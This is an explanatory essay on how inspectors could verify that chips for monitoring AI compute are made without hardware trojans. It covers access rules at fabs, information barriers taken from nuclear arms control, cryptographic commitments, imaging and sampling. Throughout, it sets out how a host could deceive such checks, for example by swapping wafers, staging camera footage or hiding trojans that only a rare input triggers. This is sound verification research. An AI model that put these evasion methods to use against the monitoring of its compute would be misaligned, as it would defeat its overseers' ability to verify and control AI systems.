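Auditors who certify smart-card fabs see much of the plant. At Hua Hong's two fabs in Wuxi, the French evaluation covers the clean rooms, server rooms, security room, warehouse and the room where staff prepare mask data. Fei writes that the plants register and escort visitors and limit access to what people need to know. Some areas require a fingerprint or a PIN as well as a badge.

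These plants promise to protect items that include the customer's layout, test data, masks, wafers and scrap. Recipes are not on Fei's list, so an auditor has little reason to read one. Hua Hong can make minor changes to a released process itself, but the customer has to acknowledge major ones. This rule would suit a treaty, because the inspecting party could have the same right as the customer without learning the settings involved.

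Site certificates typically last about two years, so an auditor probably spends no more than a few days in the plant over that period. The plant also has a commercial reason to admit the auditor, who is a contractor, and France is not China's main rival in chips or AI. Even friendly governments don't automatically accept each other's site certificates. BSI explains that when a product evaluation relies on a site certificate, the certification body decides case by case whether to include the certificate.

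The US Defense Microelectronics Activity sends its own assessors to plants seeking accreditation as trusted suppliers. The assessors check how a plant protects military chips and who has access to them, and they return to renew the accreditation. Because the assessors work for the customer's own government, their visits are evidence that a fab can tolerate government inspection, but not that it would accept inspection by a rival.

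American reviews of plants in China are a closer precedent. The US Commerce Department's Validated End-User programme let approved plants import American chipmaking equipment without a separate licence for each shipment if they agreed to on-site reviews by US officials. The rules set no fixed timetable for these reviews. Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC had this status for plants in China until the United States withdrew it at the end of 2025 and moved to annual licences.

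In those reviews, officials check whether equipment is where the company said it would be and is being used for permitted purposes, which doesn't require following a wafer. The officials represent China's main rival, but the plants belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies that wanted American machines. A Chinese company might see much less to gain from a visit.

None of these auditors stays for months, but engineers from machine suppliers often do, because the fab needs them to keep its equipment running. They may know more about a machine than the fab's own staff, and their employer may be selling the same model to a competitor. The fab accepts the risk of a leak in return for their help, which suggests that an agreement should pay the plant well for making the chips.

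### A set of rules for a fab

A separate production line would keep inspectors away from everything else in the plant, but few owners would buy a full set of machines for so small an order. An order of thirty lots is 750 wafers, about half a day's output for a fab that makes 40,000 wafers a month. A small plant that is about to close, or a research institute's line, might be available for the whole order. Otherwise the supervised lots should share the machines but travel in groups, so that the host can keep other customers' carriers away from the inspectors' posts while those lots pass through.

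Inspectors would reach each of their three posts by a fixed route with covered windows. The host would label other customers' products with code numbers and keep their masks in closed boxes. In the printing area, a separate screen would show the inspectors only the mask number, the carrier number and the number of wafers, while the machine's main screen stayed covered. Because the host controls what the separate screen displays, the inspectors would check the mask and carrier numbers against the actual mask and carrier.

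Elsewhere in the clean room, fixed cameras would watch the wafers. Inspectors could also make a limited number of surprise visits, perhaps one a month, along a route they chose. The host would have half an hour to cover screens and any open machines while other inspectors watched the exits.

Maintenance is awkward because inspectors want to check inside a newly serviced machine for hidden wafers, while the fab or the machine's maker may want to keep the parts secret. One inspector could look inside without a camera or notebook, after the host has covered the parts unrelated to holding wafers. The host could avoid this inspection by sending the supervised lots to another machine that nobody has opened since the last check.

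Each side would propose more inspectors than it needs, and the host could reject some, as under the INF Treaty. Anyone who has worked for a chipmaker or machine supplier in the past few years would be ineligible. This would exclude many of the people who understand fabs best, and the IAEA's experience at Tokai shows the risk of using inspectors who don't understand the plant. The parties could staff the posts with people trained to guard masks and count wafers, and keep a few process experts in an office outside the clean room, who would go in only if something looked wrong.

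Inspectors would write in numbered notebooks kept in a jointly locked safe. When a lot is finished, the host would have a week to mark any passages that contain process secrets. The inspectors would send home a copy without those passages, and the complete original would stay in the safe until the other side had accepted the chips. If the two sides disagreed about a passage, an arbiter chosen jointly beforehand would read it and decide, so that the host could not hide evidence of a swapped mask by calling it a trade secret.

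A delay of weeks would be dangerous if inspectors saw someone tampering with a lot. Inspectors should therefore be able to send a short standard message at any time, giving the lot number and room and stating that custody has failed. The message would contain no process information.

The host will sometimes refuse to show something nobody anticipated. It should be allowed to, but the inspectors should then be able to withhold their certificate from the wafers concerned. This has the same effect as the limit on managed access in the Additional Protocol. It also settles most disputes cheaply, because a few wafers from an old process are worth much less than a month of negotiation.

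### What an expert could learn from machines and timing

These rules keep inspectors from seeing screens and papers, but a process expert can still learn a good deal about a fab without them. For example, an inspector can roughly estimate its capacity by counting the printing machines. Suppose the inspector counts ten, knows that the model prints about 200 wafers an hour, and assumes the machines run 80 per cent of the time. Together they can print about 1.15 million patterns a month. If each wafer needs 30 patterns, the fab can finish about 38,000 wafers a month.

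Many companies publish their capacity, so revealing it may not matter much. The timing of the lots is more sensitive. Cameras at every loading door would record which machine each carrier visited, in what order and for how long. An expert who recognised the machines could read the record for one lot, about 500 entries, as an outline of the process without the settings. The times would help the expert work out some of those settings. If a type of machine deposits a film at a known rate, the time the wafers spend there gives an estimate of the film's thickness.

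Keeping an unbroken record of the wafers therefore conflicts with protecting the process. Leaving the times out of the record would make it easier for the host to hide the half hour in which it swapped a wafer. It would be better to keep the full record on a jointly locked computer at the plant and show the inspectors at their posts only whether each carrier's record is complete. They would open the full record only for a disputed lot, and only the part that covers the gap.

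The host can also obscure the timing by leaving carriers at machines for a random extra period or sending them to storage between steps. Wafer lots normally spend much of their time waiting, and delaying an order of sensors by a few more days would do little harm. Covering nameplates would help hide the machines' identity from an amateur, but an expert would recognise most of them from their shape.

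The inspectors would still learn something, and how much that matters depends mainly on the age of the process. Chipmakers introduced the 65-nanometre generation about twenty years ago, and companies in the United States, Taiwan and China all make such chips. Researchers have published the main steps, and dealers sell the machines second-hand. An American expert who worked out the order of steps in a Chinese 65-nanometre plant, or a Chinese expert who did so in a Taiwanese one, would mostly confirm what engineers in his own country already knew.

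An old plant still has secrets. Its customers may include weapons makers, and it may have developed special processes, such as a way to build permanent memory into a chip. The parties can avoid exposing those processes by choosing a design that uses only the plant's ordinary process.

For a Chinese plant, the list of machines may be the most sensitive item. American inspectors might recognise equipment that the company obtained despite US export controls, and their government would want to know. A ban on using inspection reports for export enforcement would be hard to police, since officials could claim to have another source. It would help to use neutral inspectors, or to choose a plant with no advanced production, because the American controls mainly target advanced chips and the machines that make them.

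A power sensor can be made on an old process, but a monitoring circuit built into an AI accelerator needs a process close to the newest available. Inspectors certifying such a circuit would have to work among the kind of secrets for which the Taiwanese court imposed a ten-year sentence, and even strict access rules might not persuade the owner to let them in. This is a strong reason to put the monitoring on a separate, simpler chip.

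## Instruments that confirm a fact without revealing process data

Inspectors who follow all these rules will still have questions they can't answer without the fab's secret data. For example, they need to know that the fab's corrections to the mask data did not add a circuit, but the fab will not want to show them the corrections. Nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on a similar problem since the late 1980s. A state that agrees to dismantle warheads has to convince inspectors that the warheads are real without revealing how they work.

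The laboratories' usual answer is an information barrier, a device or procedure that takes a sensitive measurement and shows only an agreed result, such as yes or no. CargoScan protected the SS-25 by leaving most of the missile out of the image, but an information barrier can measure the whole object because nobody sees the underlying data.

### Three lights for a canister of plutonium

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, which looked for a way to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under IAEA inspection. According to *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, published by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, one of the initiative's most important results was a method that checks three properties of an object from behind an information barrier. This work produced a device called AVNG. The United States paid for it, and VNIIEF,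 a Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019).

AVNG measures the neutrons and gamma rays from a sealed canister. Plutonium-240 splits spontaneously and releases neutrons in bursts, so the number of neutrons that arrive together indicates how much plutonium-240 the canister holds. The gamma rays give the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the main plutonium isotope in bombs. A computer can then calculate the total amount of plutonium. One test canister held about 230 grams of plutonium-240 at a ratio of 0.072. Dividing 230 by 0.072 gives 3.2 kilograms of plutonium-239, so the canister contained at least 3.4 kilograms of plutonium.

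Russia might consider the plutonium's mass and isotope ratio secret, so the instrument's computer only compares them with agreed thresholds. Three lights turn green or red to show whether the canister contains plutonium, whether there is more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons. Someone who sees three green lights cannot tell whether the canister holds 2.1 kilograms or 4.

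The laboratory demonstrated the device to American observers over three days in June 2009. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes seven measurements of three plutonium sources and an imitation, which gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The lights showed the correct result every time. When the operators opened a door during a secret measurement, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power, the system shut down as designed.

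Six of the seven measurements used an open mode, in which a monitor also displayed the detailed results. The device detected a groove in the canister as a sign that the contents were not secret. For the last measurement, the operators filled in the groove and removed the monitor, leaving only the lights. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) explains why results from the open mode are evidence about the secret one. One computer made the measurements and another controlled what people could see. Data could pass only from the first to the second, so the measuring computer had no information about which mode it was in and could not behave differently.

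That argument holds only if the wiring matches the drawings. The builders also knew which plutonium sources the device would measure, because Russia had made them. A dishonest builder could have programmed the device to recognise those sources and answer correctly, then give false answers for real warheads. The observers had reviewed the design for years and chose one of the sources for measurement, but they did not take the device apart.

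### The British and Norwegian device

Britain and Norway began developing an information barrier together in 2007. Since Norway has no nuclear weapons, they had to design it without discussing weapon secrets. It runs on batteries and shows only a pass or fail, based on whether the share of plutonium-239 in a sample is high enough. In 2012 the team tried it on plutonium at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, and then made its calculations more accurate. They tested the new version on standard samples in 2014.

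*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2015) describes the device as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection. The team had estimated its error rate in a laboratory, but was still working out how to interpret a pass when nobody could say what the object contained.

In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played inspectors at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The hosts would not discuss how the warhead container was made or say much about the room where the detector would stand. The inspectors could not rule out a trick with the container or the room, so they never settled on a suitable way to inspect. A fab that offered a sealed instrument would also have to let inspectors examine what surrounds the instrument, especially whatever feeds it data.

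### Authentication and certification

An information barrier has to satisfy two parties with different fears. Authentication is the process by which the inspecting party gains confidence that the device reports the true state of the object. Certification is the process by which the host satisfies itself that the device won't leak secrets. (The IAEA uses "authentication" more narrowly, for checking that data are genuine, and calls the examination of the equipment a vulnerability assessment.)

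Either process is fairly easy on its own. The inspecting party could bring a device it had built and take it home afterwards, but the host would fear that the device had recorded everything. The host could build and keep the device, but Alexander Glaser of Princeton University points out in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that such a host "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Both sides also want to be the last to examine the device in private before it is used, but only one can be.

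Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, concluded that in almost thirty years nobody had demonstrated a system that met both needs. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) notes that New START authentication was rather limited because the treaty allowed only simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), written from the viewpoint of people who look for weaknesses in security equipment, warns that information barriers are at particular risk of providing a false sense of security. A green light on a host's machine would do the same if nobody had examined the machine.

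### Building ten and choosing one

The main solution is for both sides to design the device together and build several identical copies. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron set out the procedure in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012). The host examines all the copies in private and certifies them. The inspecting party then picks one at random for the measurements and one or more to take home and dismantle. The rest go into storage under joint seal as spares. The host can let the inspectors' copies leave the country because they have never measured anything secret.

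Suppose there are ten copies, and the inspecting party chooses one for use and four to dismantle. If the host has altered two, the chance that one altered copy goes into use and the other is not dismantled is 2/10 × 5/9, or 11 per cent. The inspecting party has a 67 per cent chance of finding at least one altered copy. Altering more copies makes discovery more likely, and altering only one gives the host a 10 per cent chance of success. This assumes that engineers dismantling a copy would recognise the alteration.

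The host could also alter the copy in use after the choice. *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* (MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, 2010) stresses that random selection makes authentication easier in some ways and harder in others. Engineers get all the time they need in their own laboratory, but inspectors have to prove that nobody has touched the copy at the host's site since the choice. The paper recommends building the device from modules, so that the parties can select and dismantle cheap parts instead of whole machines, but warns that very small parts are hard to track.

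Joint design takes a long time. In *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, Luke (2010) reports that American and Russian specialists met twice a year in the early stages and spoke by telephone every month, but still should have communicated more. The project lasted so long that many of the staff changed. Luke thinks designers need to know before they start which measurement an agreement requires, because nobody can build a general-purpose information barrier. For a fab, governments should therefore settle what inspectors will check before paying for instruments.

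### Equipment that the IAEA shares with an operator

Most IAEA inspections avoid some of these difficulties because, as MacArthur and colleagues note, the agency designs, builds and authenticates its own equipment, and the host can then certify it. But some instruments serve both the agency and the plant's operator, as at J-MOX.

Shared instruments generally split the signal as close to the sensor as possible. One branch goes to the operator and the other to the inspectors, whose electronics sit in a sealed case and sign the data digitally. Protective tubing or seals show whether anyone has opened the cable between the sensor and the split. Inspectors also test the instrument with a sample whose properties they know, and specialists who did not design it look for ways to make it give false readings. The operator's branch cannot send anything back, so a fault or trick in the operator's software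 doesn't alter the inspectors' copy.

A fab's measuring machines would suit this arrangement because the fab already owns them and needs their data. But a digital signature protects data only after it is signed. If the host deceives the sensor, the inspectors receive false data with a valid signature.

### Commitments to mask data

The digital fingerprint of the mask data would be a cryptographic hash, a number that is often 256 bits long. Nobody can work back from the hash to the file, or in practice find another file with the same hash. The host can therefore keep the file secret and hand over only the hash before production starts, a step called a commitment. If the host later has to show the file, the inspectors can check that it is the original.

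The host should add a long random number to the file before hashing it. Otherwise, inspectors who already knew most of the file could guess the rest and test each guess against the hash. With the random number, the hash reveals almost nothing beyond the time the host made it.

A commitment doesn't show that the file is harmless, since the host could commit to mask data that already contain a trojan. It also doesn't show that the mask shop used that file. Inspectors would still need to measure the finished mask or see the mask-drawing machine's own computer produce the same hash.

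A fab often prints a few wafers, measures them, and orders a new mask with slightly different corrections. Moving one edge by a nanometre changes the hash as completely as adding a gate would, so inspectors who compare the old and new hashes learn that something has changed, but not what. Banning these later corrections would avoid the problem but might leave the fab with a poor yield.

The host could split the mask data into small squares, commit to each one separately and reveal only those that inspectors choose. This would reveal part of the fab's corrections and give little assurance. A die 5 millimetres across has 2,500 squares a tenth of a millimetre wide, so inspectors who opened 25 of them would have a 1 per cent chance of finding a change confined to one square.

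Checking the whole file inside a sealed computer would be better. Both sides already hold the approved layout. For each new version, the computer would check whether every edge lies within an agreed distance of its approved position and whether the layout contains any new shapes. It would show yes or no, along with the hash of the new version. Inspectors would learn that the fab had made a correction and when, but not what it was.

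The permitted distance must be small enough that the host can't use it to join two wires. If the narrowest gap in the layout is 100 nanometres and each edge may move by 20, at least 60 nanometres remain. The computer must also allow for thin bars that fabs add beside some shapes to sharpen the image. These are normally too narrow to print, but a host might change the exposure so that one does. Checking the mask data would not reveal this, so inspectors also need to compare the wafer with the layout.

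### Comparing layers in a sealed computer

After a fab prints and etches a layer, it can photograph part of the wafer with an optical machine or an electron microscope. The images reveal line widths and the exact shape of corners, details that help a competitor understand the process. A sealed computer could compare the images with the approved layout and turn on a green light if it found no unauthorised connection or component.

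Ordinary defects make a strict comparison impractical. In the example lot, 7 per cent of the dies failed their tests, so a program that rejected every difference would keep showing red. Inspectors could also count the red lights to work out the defect rate, and therefore the yield. A dust particle damages one die, but a change to a mask appears at the same place in every block that the mask prints, so the program could reject only differences that appear at the same place in two or more blocks. It would then miss a change made to a single die with an electron beam, which is another reason to keep electron-beam machines away from the lot.

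Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if inspectors may ask enough questions. If they could choose the limit for a line's width and repeat the test, each answer would halve the range of possible widths, and ten answers would narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties should therefore fix the limits beforehand and allow one comparison for each layer.

The easiest way to cheat would be to feed the computer pictures of a different wafer. Inspectors need to watch the real wafer go into the microscope and copy the data close to the microscope's detector, as the IAEA does with shared instruments. They can also test the whole system with altered dies. The fab could make a test wafer with, say, 20 different changes, and the inspectors would choose which dies to put in the microscope. MacArthur and colleagues could not think of a way to put a test sample of plutonium in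 a warhead detector without the host knowing which one it was. Test dies would be easier to disguise because they are small, harmless and almost identical.

### Footage under two keys

Cameras around the plant would also record things that the host wants to hide. Each camera could encrypt its footage so that watching it requires two keys, one held by each side. As with the wafer records, the two sides would unlock only the part that covers a gap. Each stretch of footage would include the hash of the one before, so nobody could remove an hour without leaving a break in the chain.

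The file sizes of locked footage might still reveal when certain machines were running, because video of a busy room usually takes up more storage than video of an empty one. Adding meaningless data to make all the files the same size would prevent this.

The host could put a screen in front of a camera or film a staged scene in another room. The AVNG observers faced this problem because they spent the trial in a conference room and watched the measurements on video each afternoon. According to Thron and colleagues, the observers gave the Russians an object every morning that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They also telephoned at random moments to ask the operators to "smile and wave at the camera". Software can now generate convincing video, so these checks are weaker evidence than they were in 2009. At a fab, an inspector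 could walk up to the camera, check that nothing covers it and hold up a card with a random number.

A host that had swapped a wafer would have a strong reason to lose its key, so the agreement should treat a missing host key like a broken camera and withhold the certificate from the wafers concerned. If the inspecting party refuses to use its key, it should lose the right to cite the gap as a reason for rejecting those wafers.

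### Machine logs within agreed limits

Production machines keep logs of temperatures, pressures, gas flows and times. A sealed computer could record the values for the first lot that both sides accept, then check that later lots stay within, say, 3 per cent of them. Inspectors would see only whether the whole lot passed, because a separate result for each machine would reveal which parts of the process were giving the fab trouble.

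The log is the easiest of these records to falsify, because the host's own machine writes it. Inspectors could compare it with readings from a meter on the machine's power cable, which would reveal a step that took much longer than logged but probably not a small change in temperature or gas flow. A wafer lot that passes this check still needs the tests for early ageing.

### The chips inside the instrument

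All these checks rely on cameras and computers, which themselves contain chips. If the parties could trust ordinary chips, they would not need inspectors in the fab. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, write that inspectors currently have no way to rule out hidden circuitry among millions of transistors about 50 nanometres in size.

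One way to guard against chips designed to deceive an inspection is to use old, simple ones. Kütt and Glaser built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer whose processor was designed in the 1970s and has only 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the processor and worked out its complete circuit. Its designers could hardly have planned to deceive an inspection that nobody had yet thought of. The device took two to three minutes to detect subtle differences between radioactive sources.

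Such a computer would be far too slow to compare images of a chip. At 10 nanometres per pixel, one layer of a 5-millimetre die has 250 billion pixels. If a processor performs a million steps a second and needs 40 for each pixel, one layer takes nearly four months. The computer could still do small jobs, such as checking whether two hashes match. Inspectors would also have to make sure that nobody had put a modern chip in an old case.

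Kowitt and colleagues built a device without digital chips. It sends pulses of neutrons through an object and counts the neutrons that arrive during agreed intervals, which shows whether the object absorbs neutrons as a particular isotope would. It distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium. The circuit has about 500 separate parts, each large enough to X-ray or test individually, and the full signal passes through only 15 of them. They acknowledge that someone could still substitute a part, and that they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, cables or power supply. A fab could use a circuit like this to count wafers or check a voltage, but not to compare images.

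For image comparison, the parties could buy ordinary computers at random from shops in several countries. The maker would not know which ones were going to the fab, so it could not target them. Random buying doesn't help if the maker put the same hidden function in every chip it sold, and testing may not find such a function. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* applies a method that feeds unusual inputs to devices and compares their behaviour, but a function triggered only by one particular 64-bit number would probably escape it.

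A better option is for each side to supply its own computer. Both computers would receive the same images in a shielded room, and the light would turn green only if both found nothing wrong. The inspecting party would then have to trust only its own computer to catch a trojan. To prevent leaks, that computer would never leave the room, and the host would destroy it at the end of the order. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar division of control for the computers that analyse data-centre evidence. Luke assumes that safety and security rules at a nuclear weapons site require the host to supply the equipment, but a fab should be able to accept a visitor's computer more easily.

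The inspecting party's computer could still send out secrets by showing red when it should show green. With one answer for each of thirty lots, always given at a fixed time, it could send at most 30 bits, about four letters of text. Each false red would also hold up a lot and start an investigation. Having two computers would not protect against false images, because both would receive the same ones. The inspectors' main job would therefore be to guard the microscope and its cable.

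## Testing finished chips by sampling and imaging

Once a lot is finished, inspectors can examine the chips as well as the records of how the plant made them. Tests that show a chip's circuits in detail usually destroy it, and nondestructive tests reveal little about the circuits. The table compares the main methods for a verification chip 5 millimetres square. The longer times are estimates for one instrument, scaled up from published work on much smaller areas.

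| Method | Finest visible detail | Time per chip | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional test | Does not show the circuit | Seconds | Yes |
| Power measurement | Does not show the circuit | Seconds to minutes | Yes |
| Infrared microscope, through the back | About 500 nanometres | Under an hour | Yes, if the package leaves the back bare |
| Electron microscope | A few nanometres | About 13 days for one layer | No |
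| X-rays in an ordinary laboratory | 75 to 80 nanometres | 16 years or more | No, because the chip has to be thinned |
| X-rays from a particle accelerator | 4 nanometres | More than a century | In principle |

### Tests that leave the chip usable

Functional tests, which check that a chip gives the right outputs, miss a trojan that activates only on a rare trigger. Power measurements can reveal some changes that leave the outputs correct, because every gate draws a little current when it switches. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, propose power measurement as a middle tier between functional tests and taking chips apart, which they say takes days to weeks per chip. They record the power a microcontroller (a small, simple processor) draws while running a standard program. A machine-learning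 model trained only on good chips then flags any chip whose power pattern looks unusual.

This method needs chips known to be good. If the host has put the same trojan in the whole lot, the trojan's power use will be part of the model's baseline. Inspectors could avoid this by measuring their sample chips before taking them apart, then using the ones that match the reference design as the standard for the rest. Even so, chips from one wafer vary slightly, and that variation can mask a very small trojan, as it did in the one-gate attack on a simple processor.

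Infrared light passes through silicon, so a microscope can look through the back of a die at the transistors. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* points to one such technique by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang. An ordinary infrared microscope cannot separate details less than about half a micrometre apart, and special lenses that touch the silicon improve the resolution only by a factor of a few. On a chip made in a 65-nanometre process, inspectors could recognise large blocks, such as memory, but could not detect a single altered gate. Dorschel and colleagues also consider infrared imaging too limited in resolution to replace the electron microscope.

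Infrared imaging could still be useful after the chips leave the plant. If the parties choose a package that leaves the back of the die bare, inspectors visiting a data centre could check that an installed sensor has the right overall layout. That would catch a completely different chip in the same package, but not a careful copy with a few changes.

### Taking a chip apart under the microscope

*SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on recovering circuits from chips, describes the usual procedure. The laboratory dissolves the plastic package with acid and cuts one chip in half to see what each layer is made of and how thick it is. It then strips other chips layer by layer with chemicals, polishing or a beam of ions, and has to keep the surface flat and stop before it damages the next layer. An electron microscope photographs each layer in a grid of overlapping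 images, and software stitches them together. The equipment costs millions of dollars.

Someone without the design would have to work out the whole circuit from the images. Inspectors have an easier job because they have the reference design and only need to find where the images differ from it.

The most useful test of such a comparison is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues in Germany and Belgium, who worked with Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office. They compared four real chips with their layouts. They could not add trojans to finished chips, so one team instead made ten changes at random positions in each chip's design files. The other team had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

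Four of the changes to each chip represented added cells, where the altered file showed empty filler but the chip had a working cell, and the other six represented replaced cells. (An earlier slide reverses these numbers, but the results list four additions and six replacements.) The searchers milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the cells, then photographed them. Software located each cell in the images, looked for electrical contacts where the file showed only filler, and compared each working cell with another of the same type.

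| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. Debris or dust caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, according to *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Ruhr University Bochum's press release about the study. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and a microscope built for photographing chips.

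This is encouraging for a verification chip made on an older process, but a treaty laboratory would face a harder task. The study covered only the lowest layers, so it did not test whether the method would find a rerouted wire. The software also used the chip itself as its reference for each cell type. If a host altered every copy of a cell in the same way, the copies would still match each other, so inspectors would also have to compare one cell of each type with the approved contents. The changes in the study were random, whereas a real attacker would pick replacements that look like the original.

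Puschner and colleagues published their images and software, so Dorschel and colleagues could try a different method on the same chips, one that compared contact positions instead of pictures. They averaged 50 examples of each cell type to remove dirt and noise, then checked whether each cell on the chip fitted another type better than the one in the layout. This method found all 40 changes. It gave fewer false alarms than the picture comparison on three of the chips, but more on the 65-nanometre one, where the software mistook bright blemishes for contacts.

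Better software still cannot tell some lookalike cells apart, so the parties should leave lookalikes out of the design. The 28-nanometre library contained five pairs of cells with contacts in the same places, the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none, though some of its cells were still easy to confuse.

Microscope time is a bigger obstacle than the price of the chips. The 65-nanometre scan took 23 hours for 1.85 square millimetres. At that speed, scanning one layer of a 25-square-millimetre die would take about 13 days, and the wiring layers would add to that. Most of that area is probably unnecessary, since a simple sensor that signs its readings should need far fewer cells than the half million in the scanned region. If the parties shrink the die to about 2 square millimetres, one microscope could photograph the cell layer in about a day.

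### X-ray tomography

X-rays can pass through all of a chip's layers, and a computer can combine images from many angles into a three-dimensional picture, as in a hospital scan. The sharpest images so far come from a team led by Tomas Aidukas at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. The team used X-rays from a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces very bright beams. They moved the sample through the beam in tiny steps and reconstructed the image from the overlapping patterns of scattered X-rays, a technique called ptychography. *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (Physics Today, 2024) reports that the team improved the resolution from about 15 nanometres to 4 by taking many short exposures and correcting for a wobble in the beam.

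That is sharp enough to show the transistors in an advanced chip, but the image took 40 hours and covered only a tiny part of a chip. According to EPFL's *X-ray world record*, the researchers used an ion beam to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across from a commercial chip. A die 5 millimetres square would make a million such pieces, which would take more than 4,500 years to image at 40 hours each. According to Physics Today, an upgrade to the synchrotron could in theory cut the time to one hour per piece, but the die would still take 114 years.

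X-rays could in principle image a chip without cutting it apart. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, say that X-ray ptychography can image intact dies, but that such techniques are too slow for large-scale chip inspection. They are working on faster scans that exploit a chip's flat, layered structure. These scans would also reduce the X-ray dose, which can damage the chip.

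Few plants have a synchrotron nearby. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory instrument at NIST built around a modified electron microscope. Its electron beam hits a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip and produces X-rays, which pass through the circuit to a detector. The researchers scanned about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130-nanometre chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for their previous detector. They think a scan of less than two hours would have given a similar image.

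The resolution of 75 to 80 nanometres could show wires 160 nanometres wide, but the researchers first had to thin the chip to six circuit layers, which ruined it. Even at two hours per scan, imaging a 25-square-millimetre die would take about 16 years. Commercial X-ray machines typically show details of 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, and Fonseca and colleagues write that the industry has no great option for quick, non-destructive in-house imaging below 500 nanometres.

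For now, X-rays are better suited to settling a dispute about one spot. If an electron microscope shows an unexpected connection, a laboratory could cut the same few micrometres out of another die printed at the same position and send them to a synchrotron in a neutral country. Getting an answer would take days, and neither side would have made the image.

### How many chips to examine

Suppose that a lot contains N chips, the host has altered d of them, and inspectors examine n at random. Any one altered chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. The chance that all d escape is therefore about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. If the inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, the number they need is:

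n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

The formula is an approximation, because each chip drawn slightly changes the odds for the rest, but the error is negligible here. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* describes a similar method at the IAEA. The agency considers the chance of finding at least one defective item when the defects add up to a significant quantity, and its formula is also an approximation.

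With the example lot of 60,000 good chips and a 5 per cent chance of missing every altered one, the formula gives:

| Altered chips | Chips to examine |
|---|---|
| 2,500 (one substituted wafer of 24) | 72 |
| 600 | 299 |
| 60 | about 2,920 |
| 6 | about 23,600 |
| 1 | 57,000 |

Destroying 299 sensors to detect a change to 1 per cent of the lot costs little when each is worth a few dollars. To have the same chance of finding six altered chips, inspectors would have to destroy nearly 40 per cent of the lot, and for a single altered chip 95 per cent, which defeats the purpose of making the lot. Sampling therefore protects well against widespread tampering but hardly at all against the alteration of a few chips.

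To hide a large training run, a host might need to alter 5,000 of the 1.8 million good chips in thirty lots. The formula gives a sample size of about 1,080 chips for the whole order, or 36 from each lot. A state that fears the theft of a model won't be reassured by any affordable sample, so it has to rely on custody and on limiting what the chip can send out.

Inspectors may also not need to be 95 per cent sure. If an even chance of being caught would deter the host, they need to test only 69 chips to have that chance of detecting 600 altered ones. This lower standard is reasonable when the host would lose the whole agreement if caught, but less so when a single success would give it something of lasting value, such as a stolen model.

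The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine. If they missed a random half, they would need about twice as many samples. But two cells that look identical in one chip will look identical in every chip. A larger sample won't help inspectors tell them apart, so spending on better images or a safer cell library would be more useful.

Power measurements could make rare tampering easier to catch because they can cover every chip. Suppose inspectors measure all 60,000 chips and take apart the 600 with the oddest readings. If six chips have been altered and each has an even chance of being among the 600, the inspectors have a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one, compared with 6 per cent if they choose the 600 at random. The even chance is an assumption, and it would be far too optimistic for a trojan that barely affects the power. Inspectors should therefore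 still choose some of the chips at random.

### One die from each position and wafer

Altered masks and substituted wafers leave altered chips in predictable places, so inspectors can do better than sampling at random. The 30 dies that cover every chip position on a mask can also cover all 24 wafers if inspectors take two dies from six of the wafers and one from each of the others.

This sample is certain to include a die from a substituted wafer, whereas a random sample of 30 would miss that wafer 28 per cent of the time. Inspectors should still choose at random which wafer supplies each position in the pattern, and which of the roughly 90 copies of the block each die comes from, so that the host can't prepare those dies specially.

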